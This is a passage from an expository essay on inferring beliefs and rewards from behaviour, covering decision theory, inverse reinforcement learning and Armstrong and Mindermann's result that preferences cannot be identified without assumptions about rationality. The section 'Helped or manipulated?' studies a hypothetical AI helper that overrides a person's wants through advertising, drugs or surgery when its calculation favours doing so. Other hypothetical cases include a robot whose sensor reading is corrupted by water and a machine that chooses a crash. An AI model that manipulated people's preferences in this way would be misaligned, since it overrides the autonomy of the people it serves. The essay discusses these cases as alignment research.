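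### Other rules and finer outcomes

Ramsey also assumed that credences behave like probabilities, so that a person's credence in a late train and her credence in a punctual one add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his definition of credence presupposes this. Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that we can describe a rational agent's preferences just as well without this assumption. If we multiply each of Mara's credences by 9 and add 1, her strength of belief runs from 1 for things she is sure are false to 10 for things she is sure are true. A late train then gets 3.7 and a punctual one 7.3. These add up to 11, but if they behaved like probabilities on this scale they would add up to 10, because she is sure that one or the other will happen.

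Mara's choices then require a new rule, in which she multiplies the utility of each possible prize by her strength of belief minus 1 and adds up the results. The ticket is worth 2.7 × 10 = 27 and the certain $40 is worth 9 × 3 = 27, so she is still indifferent between them. We can convert one description into the other as easily as Celsius into Fahrenheit, but the difference matters because people have often taken representation theorems to show that a rational person's beliefs must have the structure of probabilities. Zynda's example shows that this conclusion depends on assuming that the person maximizes expected utility, since the same choices also fit beliefs without that structure if she follows a different rule.

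Even that rule constrains people's choices only if we have already decided what counts as the same outcome. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome imagines a man called Maurice. He would rather visit Rome than climb mountains, because climbing frightens him. He would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather climb than stay home, because staying home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to run in a circle, which no set of utilities can match. Maurice can reply that staying home after refusing a climb is a different outcome from staying home after refusing Rome. His choices then fit a utility function over four outcomes, which assigns 4 to staying home when the alternative was Rome, 3 to visiting Rome, 2 to climbing, and 1 to staying home when the alternative was climbing.

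This defense can make any choices consistent, since we can always describe the outcomes more finely. Broome concluded that we must limit the descriptions, and proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. It seems reasonable for Maurice to mind cowardice. It would be harder to excuse someone whose choices among identical cups of tea went in circles because she cared which one the waiter had poured first. But observers can't learn from Maurice's choices which of his concerns are reasonable, and they need some view about that before they can decide whether his choices are consistent.

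### Davidson's unified theory

Ramsey's experimenter has to tell Mara what she will win and under what conditions, and Mara has to understand him. When we ask Omar how likely rain is, we need to know what he means by "rain" and "80 percent". Davidson therefore thought decision theory took for granted what his radical interpreter was trying to find out, which is what a speaker's words mean. In *Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action* (1980), he tried to work out a speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together. The interpreter's only evidence is which of two sentences the speaker would rather have be true, and the interpreter doesn't yet know what either sentence means.

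Davidson borrowed a version of decision theory from Richard Jeffrey, in which people value propositions directly, without being offered gambles. He first showed how an interpreter could use patterns in a speaker's preferences to find the expression that means "not both", from which "not", "and" and "or" can all be defined. The interpreter can then compare how much the speaker values the truth of a sentence with how much she values the truth of its denial. If something certain to be true has a value of 0, these two values, weighted by her credences, must average out to 0. If Mara values the truth of a sentence at −7 and the truth of its denial at +3, her credence in the sentence must be 0.3, because 0.3 × −7 and 0.7 × 3 cancel out. The interpreter can work this out without knowing what the sentence means. The interpreter can then watch how Mara's credences in various sentences change with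 her surroundings, and use charity to work out what the sentences mean.

If the interpreter gives up gambles and relies on preferences among propositions, those preferences usually don't determine a unique set of credences, even for a perfectly rational person, as the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed. In Mara's case, we could instead give her a credence of 0.2 in the sentence and values of −10.5 and +2.625, which also cancel out. If we adjust everything else she values by the same formula, her ranking of all propositions stays the same. The credences are unique only if there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be for her.

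### Learning rewards when the beliefs are known

Computer scientists often study an easier problem, in which the observer already knows the agent's beliefs because the agent knows exactly how its world works. The world consists of a set of states and the probabilities, called the dynamics, that each action will lead from one state to another. The agent collects rewards, and a reward one step later is worth only γ times as much to it now, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer who knows the states, dynamics and discount factor tries to infer the agent's reward function from its policy.

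Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They assumed that the agent's policy is optimal and described all the reward functions that would make it so. A policy is optimal if the agent can't gain by departing from it for a single step in any state. Each possible departure gives one inequality that the rewards must satisfy, and usually infinitely many reward functions satisfy them all. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy equally good.

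*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this non-identifiability into two kinds. It is representational when the reward functions differ only in how we write them down. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which we get by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. The paper also includes a reward of zero in every state, because no experiment can rule it out. Non-identifiability is experimental when two reward functions would lead to different behavior in some situations, but the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in any of them. A mouse that always takes the left-hand passage to its food may like something in that passage, or may just find it shorter. A psychologist can find out which by moving the walls to change the lengths of the passages.

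Amin and Singh proved that an observer who can choose the environments, and who sees the agent's best policy in each, can remove all the experimental non-identifiability. The number of environments she needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem. If she has to choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment each time does nearly as well as the best strategy. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks, to predict what the agent would want in new ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments do not necessarily help if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

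### Potential shaping

Amin and Singh assumed that rewards depend only on which state the agent reaches. If a reward can also depend on where the agent came from, there is another kind of ambiguity, which survives any change in the dynamics. Ng and his colleagues described it in 1999 and called it potential shaping. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Then change the reward for every move from a state *s* to a state *s′* as follows:

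*R′* = *R* + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

For example, Vera is a painter who spends each day either at home or in her studio. Her discount factor is 0.9. Under the original reward function, she gets a reward of 1 for each day she stays on in the studio and 0 otherwise. We now give the studio a potential of 20 and her home a potential of 0.

| Move | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
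| Home to home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Home to studio | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = +18 | 18 |
| Studio to studio | 1 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | −1 |
| Studio to home | 0 | 0 − 20 = −20 | −20 |

The two reward functions describe very different people. The original Vera enjoys being in her studio, while the new one mildly dislikes every day there but loves arriving and hates leaving. They still behave identically. If Vera starts in the studio and stays forever, her discounted rewards total 10 under the original function and −10 under the new one. If she goes home for good, the totals are 0 and −20, so staying is better by 10 in both cases. If she starts at home and moves to the studio for good, both totals are 9, compared with 0 for staying at home.

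This works for any potentials, because the changes cancel out along whatever path Vera takes. After discounting, tomorrow's move takes away exactly what today's move added for tomorrow's state, leaving only the potential of the state she started in. Every plan from that state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and her ranking of the plans stays the same. This holds in any environment, so building a second studio or canceling her bus wouldn't help us tell the two Veras apart.

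A change in her patience would distinguish the original rewards from the new ones. If Vera's discount factor rose to 0.99, the original rewards would still keep her in the studio. Under the new ones, staying would give her −1 a day, for a discounted total of −100, while going home for good would total −20, so she would leave. The changes to her rewards would no longer cancel out, because we calculated them for a discount factor of 0.9.

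### What optimal and noisy choices leave open

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the most complete account of what remains ambiguous. It compares agents that always choose the best action with agents that are only noisily optimal. In its main example of noisy optimality, the agent takes every action sometimes but takes better actions more often. The probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times the action's value, where β is a fixed number that controls the amount of noise.

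If we know the formula for an agent's mistakes, they make its preferences easier to infer. A man who always orders tea when he could have coffee or cocoa shows us that he likes tea best, but not which of the other two he prefers. If he instead orders tea 70 percent of the time, coffee 20 percent and cocoa 10 percent, we can infer that he prefers coffee to cocoa. If β is 1, we can also calculate that tea's utility exceeds coffee's by 1.25 (the natural logarithm of 70/20) and coffee's exceeds cocoa's by 0.69.

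Skalse and Abate proved that noisily optimal behavior determines the reward function except for potential shaping and one other kind of change, which they call redistribution. It therefore fully determines how the agent ranks all possible policies in that environment. Perfectly optimal behavior usually reveals only which policies are best, not how the agent would rank the rest, and it reveals all the best policies only if the observer can see every action that is tied for best. The only environments in which optimal behavior always reveals the full ranking have one state and two actions.

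Redistribution means changing the rewards for different results of an action while keeping their average the same. Suppose a bus takes Vera to the harbor or to the park, each with probability one half. Rewards of 4 for the harbor and 0 for the park average 2, and so do rewards of 0 for the harbor and 4 for the park, so we can't tell which place she likes from whether she takes the bus. Rewards for things that never happen in that environment can also take any value.

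If the bus starts going only to the harbor, it now matters which rewards are correct. Skalse and Abate proved that whenever the dynamics change, the rewards we inferred in the old environment may lead to the wrong policy in the new one. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless Vera's actions make no difference to where she ends up. They measured the distance between two reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how badly someone could go wrong by following one when the other is correct. However small the change in the dynamics or the discount factor, the observed behavior is compatible with reward functions whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to it.

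They admit that this may seem surprising, because we would expect a small change to do little harm. It happens because very large rewards can cancel out. Vera might value the harbor at 1,000 and the park at −1,000, or the other way round, and either way an even chance of the two is worth nothing to her. If the bus begins going to the harbor 51 percent of the time, a ride is worth 20 to her in the first case and −20 in the second. The result describes the worst case, and most people don't have strong preferences that happen to cancel out exactly. But to rule out such cases, we have to assume something about what people are likely to want.

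Observing Vera in both environments would help, because her response to the new bus route would show which place she likes. Skalse and Abate report that Cao and colleagues (2021) reduced the ambiguity by combining observations from several environments. Changing the dynamics can therefore reduce the ambiguity due to redistribution, but the ambiguity due to potential shaping remains until the discount factor changes too.

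### Learning beliefs when the goal is known

Inverse reinforcement learning works out an agent's goal from its policy and its model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can also do the reverse, working out the agent's model from its policy and goal, if the agent can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals. Such an agent can't do well without an accurate model of what its actions lead to.

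The observer learns less when she has seen the agent in only one environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that the agent always maximizes expected utility according to its own model of cause and effect, and that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where it learned. The observer can see its decisions, their results and the utility it gets. Even so, she may be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation.

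Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B. A succeeds with 60 percent of patients and B with 40 percent. Blood pressure also affects the result. Among the 40 percent of patients whose blood pressure is at a certain level, A always succeeds and B succeeds half the time. Suppose doctors then give everyone a second drug that brings their blood pressure to that level. Bellot and colleagues describe two models of cause and effect that the system might have learned, both of which fit every observation so far. In one, the second drug raises A's success rate to 80 percent and lowers B's to 20, so the system will choose A. In the other, it lowers A's rate to 40 percent and raises B's to 80, so the system will choose B.

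The observations limit what the system can believe. Among the 40 percent of patients who already had that blood pressure, A succeeded with all and B with half, which contributes 0.2 to A's advantage in the whole population. Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent would respond to either treatment after the drug changed their blood pressure, so they could raise or lower A's advantage by up to 0.6. The system must therefore believe that A's advantage is between −0.4 and 0.8. If 90 percent of patients had already had that blood pressure, with the same success rates, they would have contributed 0.45 and the other 10 percent could have changed A's advantage by at most 0.1, so the observer would know that the system will choose A.

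Bellot and colleagues proved in general when an observer can rule out a decision in this way. Seeing the agent in several environments narrows the range of decisions it might make in a new situation. But if she knows only that something about the new situation will be different, and not how, she can't rule out any decision. Some beliefs also stay hidden however much of this evidence she has. For example, she can't find out whether the agent thinks a patient would have done equally well had they belonged to a different social group, because that belief is about something that never happens.

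These results assume that the observer sees the agent's real utility. The medical system might have learned to pursue something slightly different from its designers' measure of health. Bellot and colleagues found that if we assume nothing about how the two are related, we learn nothing about what the system will do in the new situation. If we assume that it counts a patient as healthy at least 90 percent of the time when the designers' measure does, we can still say something, but the lowest possible value of A's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64, and B's from −0.8 to −0.82.

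## What happens when we do not know how rational the agent is?

If the observer assumes the agent is rational, it knows how the agent's preferences lead to actions. The agent takes the best option, or it makes random mistakes according to a known formula. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption, so their observer has to infer both the reward function and the planner, which turns the reward function into actions.

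### Felix's diet

Their framework starts with a world model that contains states, actions and dynamics but no rewards. Rewards can range from −1 to 1, and a policy picks one action for each state.

For example, Felix buys lunch every day at a shop that sells salad and cake. At night he goes to the fridge in the house he shares, which always contains both. He always takes salad at the shop and cake at night. His world has two states, shop and night, which alternate whatever he does. He has two possible actions in each state, so there are four possible policies.

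Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows both the world model and the policy completely. She can't learn anything more by watching Felix, because she can already predict everything he does. The states can include his whole history, so the policy can cover what he does after a bad day or what he says when someone asks about his diet.

Someone who can predict what Felix will do may still want to know his reward function in order to help him. A machine that only imitated Felix would go on eating cake at night. His housemate Greta, who does the shopping, has to decide whether to keep cake in the fridge, and even a perfect prediction that he will eat it isn't enough for her to decide.

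Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner *p* and a reward function *R* compatible with a policy if *p*(*R*) equals that policy. Here are five pairs compatible with Felix's policy.

| | Reward function | Planner | His mistakes | Best lunch and night meal for him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Salad +1, cake −1 | Takes the higher reward at the shop, and cake at night whatever the rewards | At night | Salad, salad |
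| Creature of habit | 0 for everything | Takes salad at the shop and cake at night whatever the rewards | None | Anything |
| Contented | +1 for salad at the shop and cake at night, 0 otherwise | Takes the higher reward | None | Salad, cake |
| Self-defeating | −1 for salad at the shop and cake at night, 0 otherwise | Takes the lower reward | At both | Cake, salad |
| Embarrassed | Salad −1, cake +1 | Takes the lower reward at the shop, and cake at night whatever the rewards | At the shop | Cake, cake |

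Felix's friends would probably choose the weak-willed pair. He wants to be healthy, but he can't resist cake at night.

The next three pairs are degenerate, meaning that one half accounts for all the behavior. The creature of habit has no wants, and his planner contains the policy. In the contented pair, the reward function contains the policy, since it gives 1 to whatever Felix does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this pair's planner greedy because it maximizes only immediate reward. The pair resembles Maurice's defense of his travel plans, since it treats cake at night and cake at lunch as different things to want.

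The last two pairs come from reversing earlier ones. The negative of a planner, −*p*, turns each reward function into the behavior *p* would produce from its reverse. Reversing the reward function as well cancels this out, as Paul's two reversals did, so −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Reversing both halves of the contented pair gives the self-defeating one, and doing the same to the weak-willed pair gives the embarrassed one. Embarrassed Felix loves cake, but something about the shop, perhaps the other customers, makes him do the opposite of what he wants. At night, when nobody is looking, he gets what he wants.

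### Any want can explain any behavior

In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is, and so produces it from the given one. Felix might want above all to be thin, to be fat, or to annoy the baker, and a planner that ignores his wants would still have him buy salad at lunch and eat cake at night.

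Many planners create this problem, not only the silly one. Suppose that rewards can only be −1, 0 or 1. Felix's two states and two actions then allow 81 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁸¹ planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce Felix's policy. If the observer thinks all planners are equally likely whatever Felix wants, his policy has a probability of one quarter under every reward function. Learning his whole policy therefore won't change her opinion about what he wants.

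Most of these planners don't resemble any way of thinking, and nobody would consider them all equally likely. But the observer needs some basis for judging which ones are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of a policy, given a reward function, is undefined until we assign probabilities to the planners. They compare this to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. An obvious way to assign the probabilities is to favor simple explanations, and the rest of their paper tests this idea.

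The second half of the theorem is that, for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes the planner produce that policy. Felix's behavior therefore can't refute a theory of how he reasons unless, under that theory, he could never behave as he does. For example, we can always assume that he is perfectly rational, because the contented pair fits his behavior.

Even knowing the correct planner may not be enough to identify Felix's preferences. The weak-willed planner takes cake at night whatever Felix wants, so his behavior at night gives no evidence about his wants. His lunches show only that he doesn't prefer cake to salad at the shop. Anyone who concludes that he would also be better off with salad at night is assuming that his wants don't change with the time of day.

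### Why watching him elsewhere does not help

More environments do help when the agent is rational. Amin and Singh describe how an experimenter can use them to offer the agent choices between pairs of states until she finds the ones it likes most and least. For each other state, she then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, much as Ramsey would do with Mara. Noise doesn't prevent this kind of inference. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if rewards depend only on the state and the action, two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to determine them up to a constant.

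Suppose the experimenter unknowingly tests an agent that, like Paul, always takes what it wants least. It picks the worst state in every comparison, so she records that state as the best, and all her later measurements are reversed too. She ends up with a precise reward function that is the reverse of the true one.

Observing Felix in a new environment adds states to his world and entries to his policy, and the first theorem applies to the longer policy as well. Suppose he eats salad at night when he stays in a hotel. Perhaps he is weak-willed and only his own fridge tempts him, or perhaps he is embarrassed and minds what the waiters think. When he says in the morning that he wishes he hadn't eaten the cake, he may be sincere, or he may be embarrassed again. Both stories still predict everything he does, though most people would eventually find one of them too strained to believe, just as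 most would give up on the translator who insists on rabbit parts.

Knowing what kind of mistake Felix makes helps the observer, although she may still need the right observations. Suppose she knows that he counts anything that happens after tonight at half its value, and she works out from how often he wavers that cake is worth 1 more to him than salad at the moment he chooses. Cake might give him 2 units of pleasure now and 2 of discomfort tomorrow, since 2 − 1 = 1. Or it might give him 5 of pleasure and 8 of discomfort, since 5 − 4 = 1. If he gave tomorrow its full weight, he would be indifferent in the first case and much prefer salad in the second. She can find out which case is right by asking him to order a day ahead, when the pleasure and the discomfort are both in the future.

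*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that when people put too much weight on the near future, their choices can leave the reward function too ambiguous for an observer to work out what they would do without the bias, even if she models it correctly. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study people who are still learning to get what they want. They assume either that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero or that the learner's behavior approaches a noisily optimal policy. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the rewards, and prove that in other cases no guarantee is possible. All these results rely on an assumption about how the person goes wrong, which Felix's observer doesn't have.

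### Half of the worst case

Greta might look for a plan that works reasonably well whatever Felix wants. Suppose she decides what he eats on each of the next ten nights, and his reward for a meal depends only on the food. If he is weak-willed, each salad is worth 1 to him and each cake −1, so ten salads total 10 and ten cakes total −10. If he is embarrassed, the totals are reversed.

If she serves seven salads and three cakes and he wants salad, the total is 4, so her regret (the shortfall from the best possible total) is 6. If he wants cake, the total is −4 and her regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any menu, so one of them is always at least 10. Five salads and five cakes give a regret of 10 either way, which is the lowest she can guarantee. This is half the regret of 20 from serving the wrong food every night.

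The same argument works for any reward function *R*. Let *M* and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that a helper could achieve under *R*, and let *v* be the total that her own policy achieves. Her regret is *M* − *v*. If the true reward function is −*R*, the best possible total is −*m* and hers is −*v*, so her regret is *v* − *m*. The two regrets add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one of them is half of *M* − *m* or more. *M* − *m* is also the regret of the worst possible policy. If we choose *R* to make it as large as possible, then whatever policy the helper adopts, her regret under at least one of *R* and −*R* is at least half the largest possible regret. She can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what she has seen.

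Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved this result for a different problem, in which a machine learns from a reward signal that may be faulty. In their example, a house robot gets the highest possible reading when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. The shower reading may be wrong and the true reward low, but the reading for baking cakes may be the wrong one instead. If any fault is possible, the readings give the robot no basis for choosing. Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, since the readings then have no connection with the true rewards, and they went on to study what a machine can do if faults are limited. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem by treating Felix's behavior as a faulty signal of what he wants, with his planner as the source of the faults.

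Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction calls the possible regret "near-maximal", although their theorem guarantees only half the maximum. The stronger description is correct in some cases. If Felix's tastes can vary from night to night, any fixed menu might be wrong on all ten nights, for a regret of 20. If Greta instead tosses a coin each night, her expected regret is at most 10, whatever his tastes are.

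The bound also doesn't measure how likely the bad outcome is. If Greta is 99 percent sure that Felix wants salad, serving it every night has an expected regret of only 0.2. But her confidence can't come from his behavior, which is the same in both cases. Others often cite a shorter version of the result. For example, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, write that we can't infer preferences from behavior alone. This is accurate if "alone" means without any assumption about how people plan.

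A reward function can lead to terrible choices without being completely reversed. Cross and colleagues describe a machine that controls two railway switches. People give values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three settings that let both trains through, and 0 to the one that makes them crash. The machine has learned the first three values correctly but gives the crash a value of 1, so it will choose the crash.

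### Where the comparison with temperature fails

Davidson thought rival interpretations were as harmless as rival temperature scales, and he made the same point about utilities. *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski 1994) quotes his example. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly describe how much someone values three alternatives, so do −17, −2 and 13. We get the second set by multiplying the first by 15 and subtracting 32, so a friend using either set would give the same advice.

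Reversing the numbers reverses the advice, as it did for Ruth and Paul. The five explanations of Felix give even less guidance. There are four ways to choose his lunch and his night meal, and four of the explanations in the table each lead to a different recommendation. If he is a creature of habit, as the fifth explanation has it, he doesn't care which he gets.

The comparison with temperature holds for predicting Felix, but not for helping him. To predict him, we use the whole pair of planner and reward function. Imagine a thermometer whose numbers fall as the day gets warmer, with a label that explains this. Nobody who reads the label will be misled. Embarrassed Felix's rewards have the opposite sign, but his planner works like the label because it shows how those rewards lead to action. If "reward" means only a number that a planner uses to produce behavior, the weak-willed and embarrassed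 pairs differ only in notation. But Greta, who wants to help Felix, takes only the reward function. She leaves out his planner because she wants to avoid his mistakes, and then chooses the meals herself. This is like copying down the thermometer's numbers without the label.

The philosopher Piers Rawling raised a related problem in 2006. Rival scales of length all measure the same objects, and rival interpretations should likewise have something in common. Rawling argues that this can't be the person's beliefs and desires, because these vary between interpretations and don't even correspond one to one. A movement might be a signal on one interpretation, with beliefs and intentions behind it, and just a scratch on another. Similarly, Felix has strong wants if he is weak-willed and none if he is a creature of habit. Rawling concludes that, apart from what charity requires, good interpretations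 must agree only about how the person is disposed to behave, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the policy.

Charity counts against self-defeating Felix, as it did against Paul, because he gets every choice wrong. But weak-willed Felix and embarrassed Felix each make one mistake a day, so an interpreter who tries to minimize mistakes has no reason to choose between them. She would prefer the contented pair, in which he makes no mistakes, and Greta would then go on buying cake. Armstrong and Mindermann object to inferring preferences from choices in this way, because people who fail at something they could have achieved didn't necessarily want to fail.

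### Helped or manipulated?

A helper may also change what people do, for example by showing them advertisements. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper adds this possibility to the model. The helper acts first. It can leave the person alone, or it can override him by choosing any reward function and turning him into someone who maximizes it perfectly. In practice, overriding him might involve propaganda, drugs or even brain surgery. The person's policy covers both situations, including what he would do after being overridden.

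Suppose, as the appendix does, that the person is rational when left alone. Felix then buys salad for lunch because he wants it. If a bakery runs an advertising campaign that makes him buy cake, three explanations fit everything he does:

- He is rational throughout, and his reward function favors salad if he hasn't seen the campaign and cake if he has.
- The campaign has taken over his choices, but by coincidence his reward function does favor cake once he has seen it.
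- The campaign has taken over his choices, and his reward function still favors salad.

The only combination his behavior rules out is that he is rational throughout and always wants salad, because then he would still be buying it.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that a helper overrides someone's reward function when it puts him in a situation where his own policy leads to high regret. With rewards of 1 for the food he wants and −1 for the other, Felix's regret from ten lunches of cake is 20 if he still wants salad and 0 if he now wants cake. Whether the bakery informed or manipulated him therefore depends on which pair of planner and reward function we choose, and his behavior doesn't determine that choice.

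The definition also doesn't treat inaction as neutral. If a helper could make someone perfectly rational and doesn't, it leaves them with avoidable regret, which counts as overriding them. On the weak-willed reading, any such helper that left Felix alone with the fridge would be overriding him. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their model doesn't yet include ideas such as self-determination, which we would need to explain why leaving him alone is different from overriding him.

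The appendix also shows why a helper trying to do its best for someone might override him. Suppose a machine is 99 percent sure that Felix's wants stay the same whatever it does to him, and gives a 1 percent chance to the theory that the wants it creates are really his. If the machine leaves him alone, he gets 0.8 from each of ten salads, a total of 8 on either theory. The machine could instead make him long for salads with a paper flag in them. These are worth 7.99 in total by his old standards and 10 by the new ones. The expected value of overriding him is 0.99 × 7.99 + 0.01 × 10 = 8.01, so the machine does it. Even a very unlikely theory about Felix can change the decision, because the machine can choose new wants that are easy to satisfy and leave him almost as well off by his old standards.

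If the person isn't fully rational, the machine doesn't need the unlikely theory to improve his outcome according to the reward function it has inferred. It can make him pursue that function without mistakes. If it infers that Felix is weak-willed, it will stop him eating cake at night, and if it infers that he is embarrassed, it will have him eat cake at lunch as well.

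## Does choosing the simplest explanation solve the problem?

A planner that arbitrarily assigns one of Felix's four policies to each of the 81 reward functions takes 162 bits (zeros and ones) to write out. The planner "Take the food with the higher reward" needs only one short instruction. An observer who prefers simple explanations would assign almost no probability to the arbitrary planners, and she might hope this is enough to find out what Felix wants.

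### Measuring simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. No method can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object, so their argument is about what an ideal observer would conclude, not a procedure someone could run.

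A simplicity prior gives a higher starting probability to objects with shorter descriptions. In the standard version, the probability is proportional to 2 to the power of minus the description's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the probability.

Simplicity priors usually avoid the "no free lunch" theorems, which say that no method of learning beats any other on average if every possible world is equally likely. Suppose a lamp has flashed red and green alternately 100 times. Only two sequences of 101 flashes start this way, one ending in red and the other in green. If all sequences are equally likely, we can learn nothing about the next flash from the first 100. But suppose we use a simplicity prior that halves a program's probability for each extra bit of length. "Alternate forever" is a short program, and "alternate 100 times and then break the pattern" is the same program plus the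 number 100, which takes about 7 bits to write. The odds that the pattern will continue are therefore about 128 to 1.

An observer who thinks all planners equally likely also can't learn what Felix wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call it surprising that a simplicity prior doesn't also help her.

### Six short operations

A few lines of code can turn any planner-reward pair that explains Felix's behavior, however sensible, into a degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann use six basic operations, listed here in the order they apply to Felix's case.

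| Operation | Felix's case |
|---|---|
| Run a planner on its reward function to get a policy | Weak-willed Felix's pair yields salad at the shop, cake at night |
| Turn a policy into a planner that produces it whatever the rewards | A planner that always yields those two meals |
| Add a reward of 0 for everything to a planner | The creature of habit |
| Turn a policy into a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to anything else | +1 for salad at the shop and cake at night |
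| Add the greedy planner, which takes the highest immediate reward, to a reward function | Contented Felix |
| Reverse both halves of a pair | Contented Felix becomes self-defeating, and weak-willed Felix becomes embarrassed |

Combining these gives four conversions. One turns any pair into the creature of habit, one into the contented pair and one into the self-defeating pair. The fourth reverses both halves of the pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call a computer language *c*-reasonable if none of the four ever lengthens a pair's shortest description by more than *c* bits.

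Their Proposition 7 is that, in a *c*-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are all within *c* bits of the simplest pair that fits the person's policy. Suppose that *c* is 50 and that the simplest pair that fits Felix's policy takes 1,000 bits. Converting it into the creature of habit adds at most 50 bits, so the creature of habit takes at most 1,050. It also takes at least 1,000, because it fits the policy too and no pair that fits is shorter. The same reasoning applies to the other two degenerate pairs.

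By Proposition 8, reversing both halves of a pair, which leaves the policy unchanged, changes the pair's length by at most *c* bits. The bound holds in both directions because reversing a pair twice restores the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both propositions for any *c*-reasonable language, but they don't prove that *c* is small in the languages we would actually use. They point out that each operation is easy to program. For example, finding the highest reward usually takes a loop and a comparison. But they give no figure for *c*, and say only that a reasonable language has a *c* "that we feel is intuitively low enough".

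Some languages plainly fail this test. The shortest descriptions of the same thing in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That constant can be as large as we like. We could invent a language in which the symbol 0 stands for weak-willed Felix and every other pair takes a million bits to describe. A simplicity prior based on that language would pick out weak-willed Felix, but only because we had built the answer into the language. Computer scientists have no agreed account of what makes a language reasonable.

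Even in a reasonable language, neither proposition shows that an observer who prefers simple explanations will go wrong. The degenerate pairs are close in complexity to the simplest pair, but the simplest pair might be the one that describes Felix as weak-willed. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need Conjecture 9, which they can't prove. Under this conjecture, a reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgments about rationality, is not close in complexity to the simplest. They don't define "reasonable" formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

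### The evidence for Conjecture 9

Armstrong and Mindermann first argue that a reasonable description of a person contains a great deal of information. One of their examples is the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number affects someone's judgment. The psychologist Dan Ariely and his colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable planner has to include this bias and specify how strong it is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it varies between people. A reasonable pair also implies how large a mistake the person would be making in every situation they could face. The creature of habit and contented Felix never make mistakes, and self-defeating Felix always makes the same one, so describing their mistakes takes almost no information.

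People may underestimate how much information this is because they find it easy to judge whether others are being sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this ability to social skills, which feel simple to us but are very hard to program.

They also argue that reasonable pairs contain information that isn't in the behavior. Joan Miller compared how Americans and Indians explained the same actions and found systematic differences, which she attributed to different cultural ideas of what a person is. People within one culture also disagree about what is rational. Psychologists have studied this using a puzzle due to the economist Maurice Allais, which in its usual form involves two choices:

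- $1 million for certain, or a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing.
- An 11 percent chance of $1 million, or a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first case and the chance of $5 million in the second. No set of utilities can make both choices maximize expected utility, because the second case is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from each option. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which answers were rational. Some participants changed their minds when Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers. Other researchers found that the order of survey questions can affect what people say about their values.

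If a judge's culture, personality and recent conversations affect how she divides behavior into wants and mistakes, the division contains information about her as well as about the person she is judging. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that specifying the division takes extra bits.

This evidence supports the claim that some extra information is needed, but it doesn't show how much. Choosing between an American and an Indian explanation of an action takes one bit. If *c* is 50, a reasonable pair must involve more than 50 independent choices like this to be more than *c* bits longer than the simplest pair. A whole human life plausibly involves that many, since anchoring alone might require dozens of numbers. But nobody has counted the choices, and some might follow from a few general facts about how brains work.

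Armstrong and Mindermann's last argument is that people have long looked for a simple rule for turning behavior into preferences, and nobody has found one. They acknowledge that this is an indication, not a proof.

### Penalizing slow explanations

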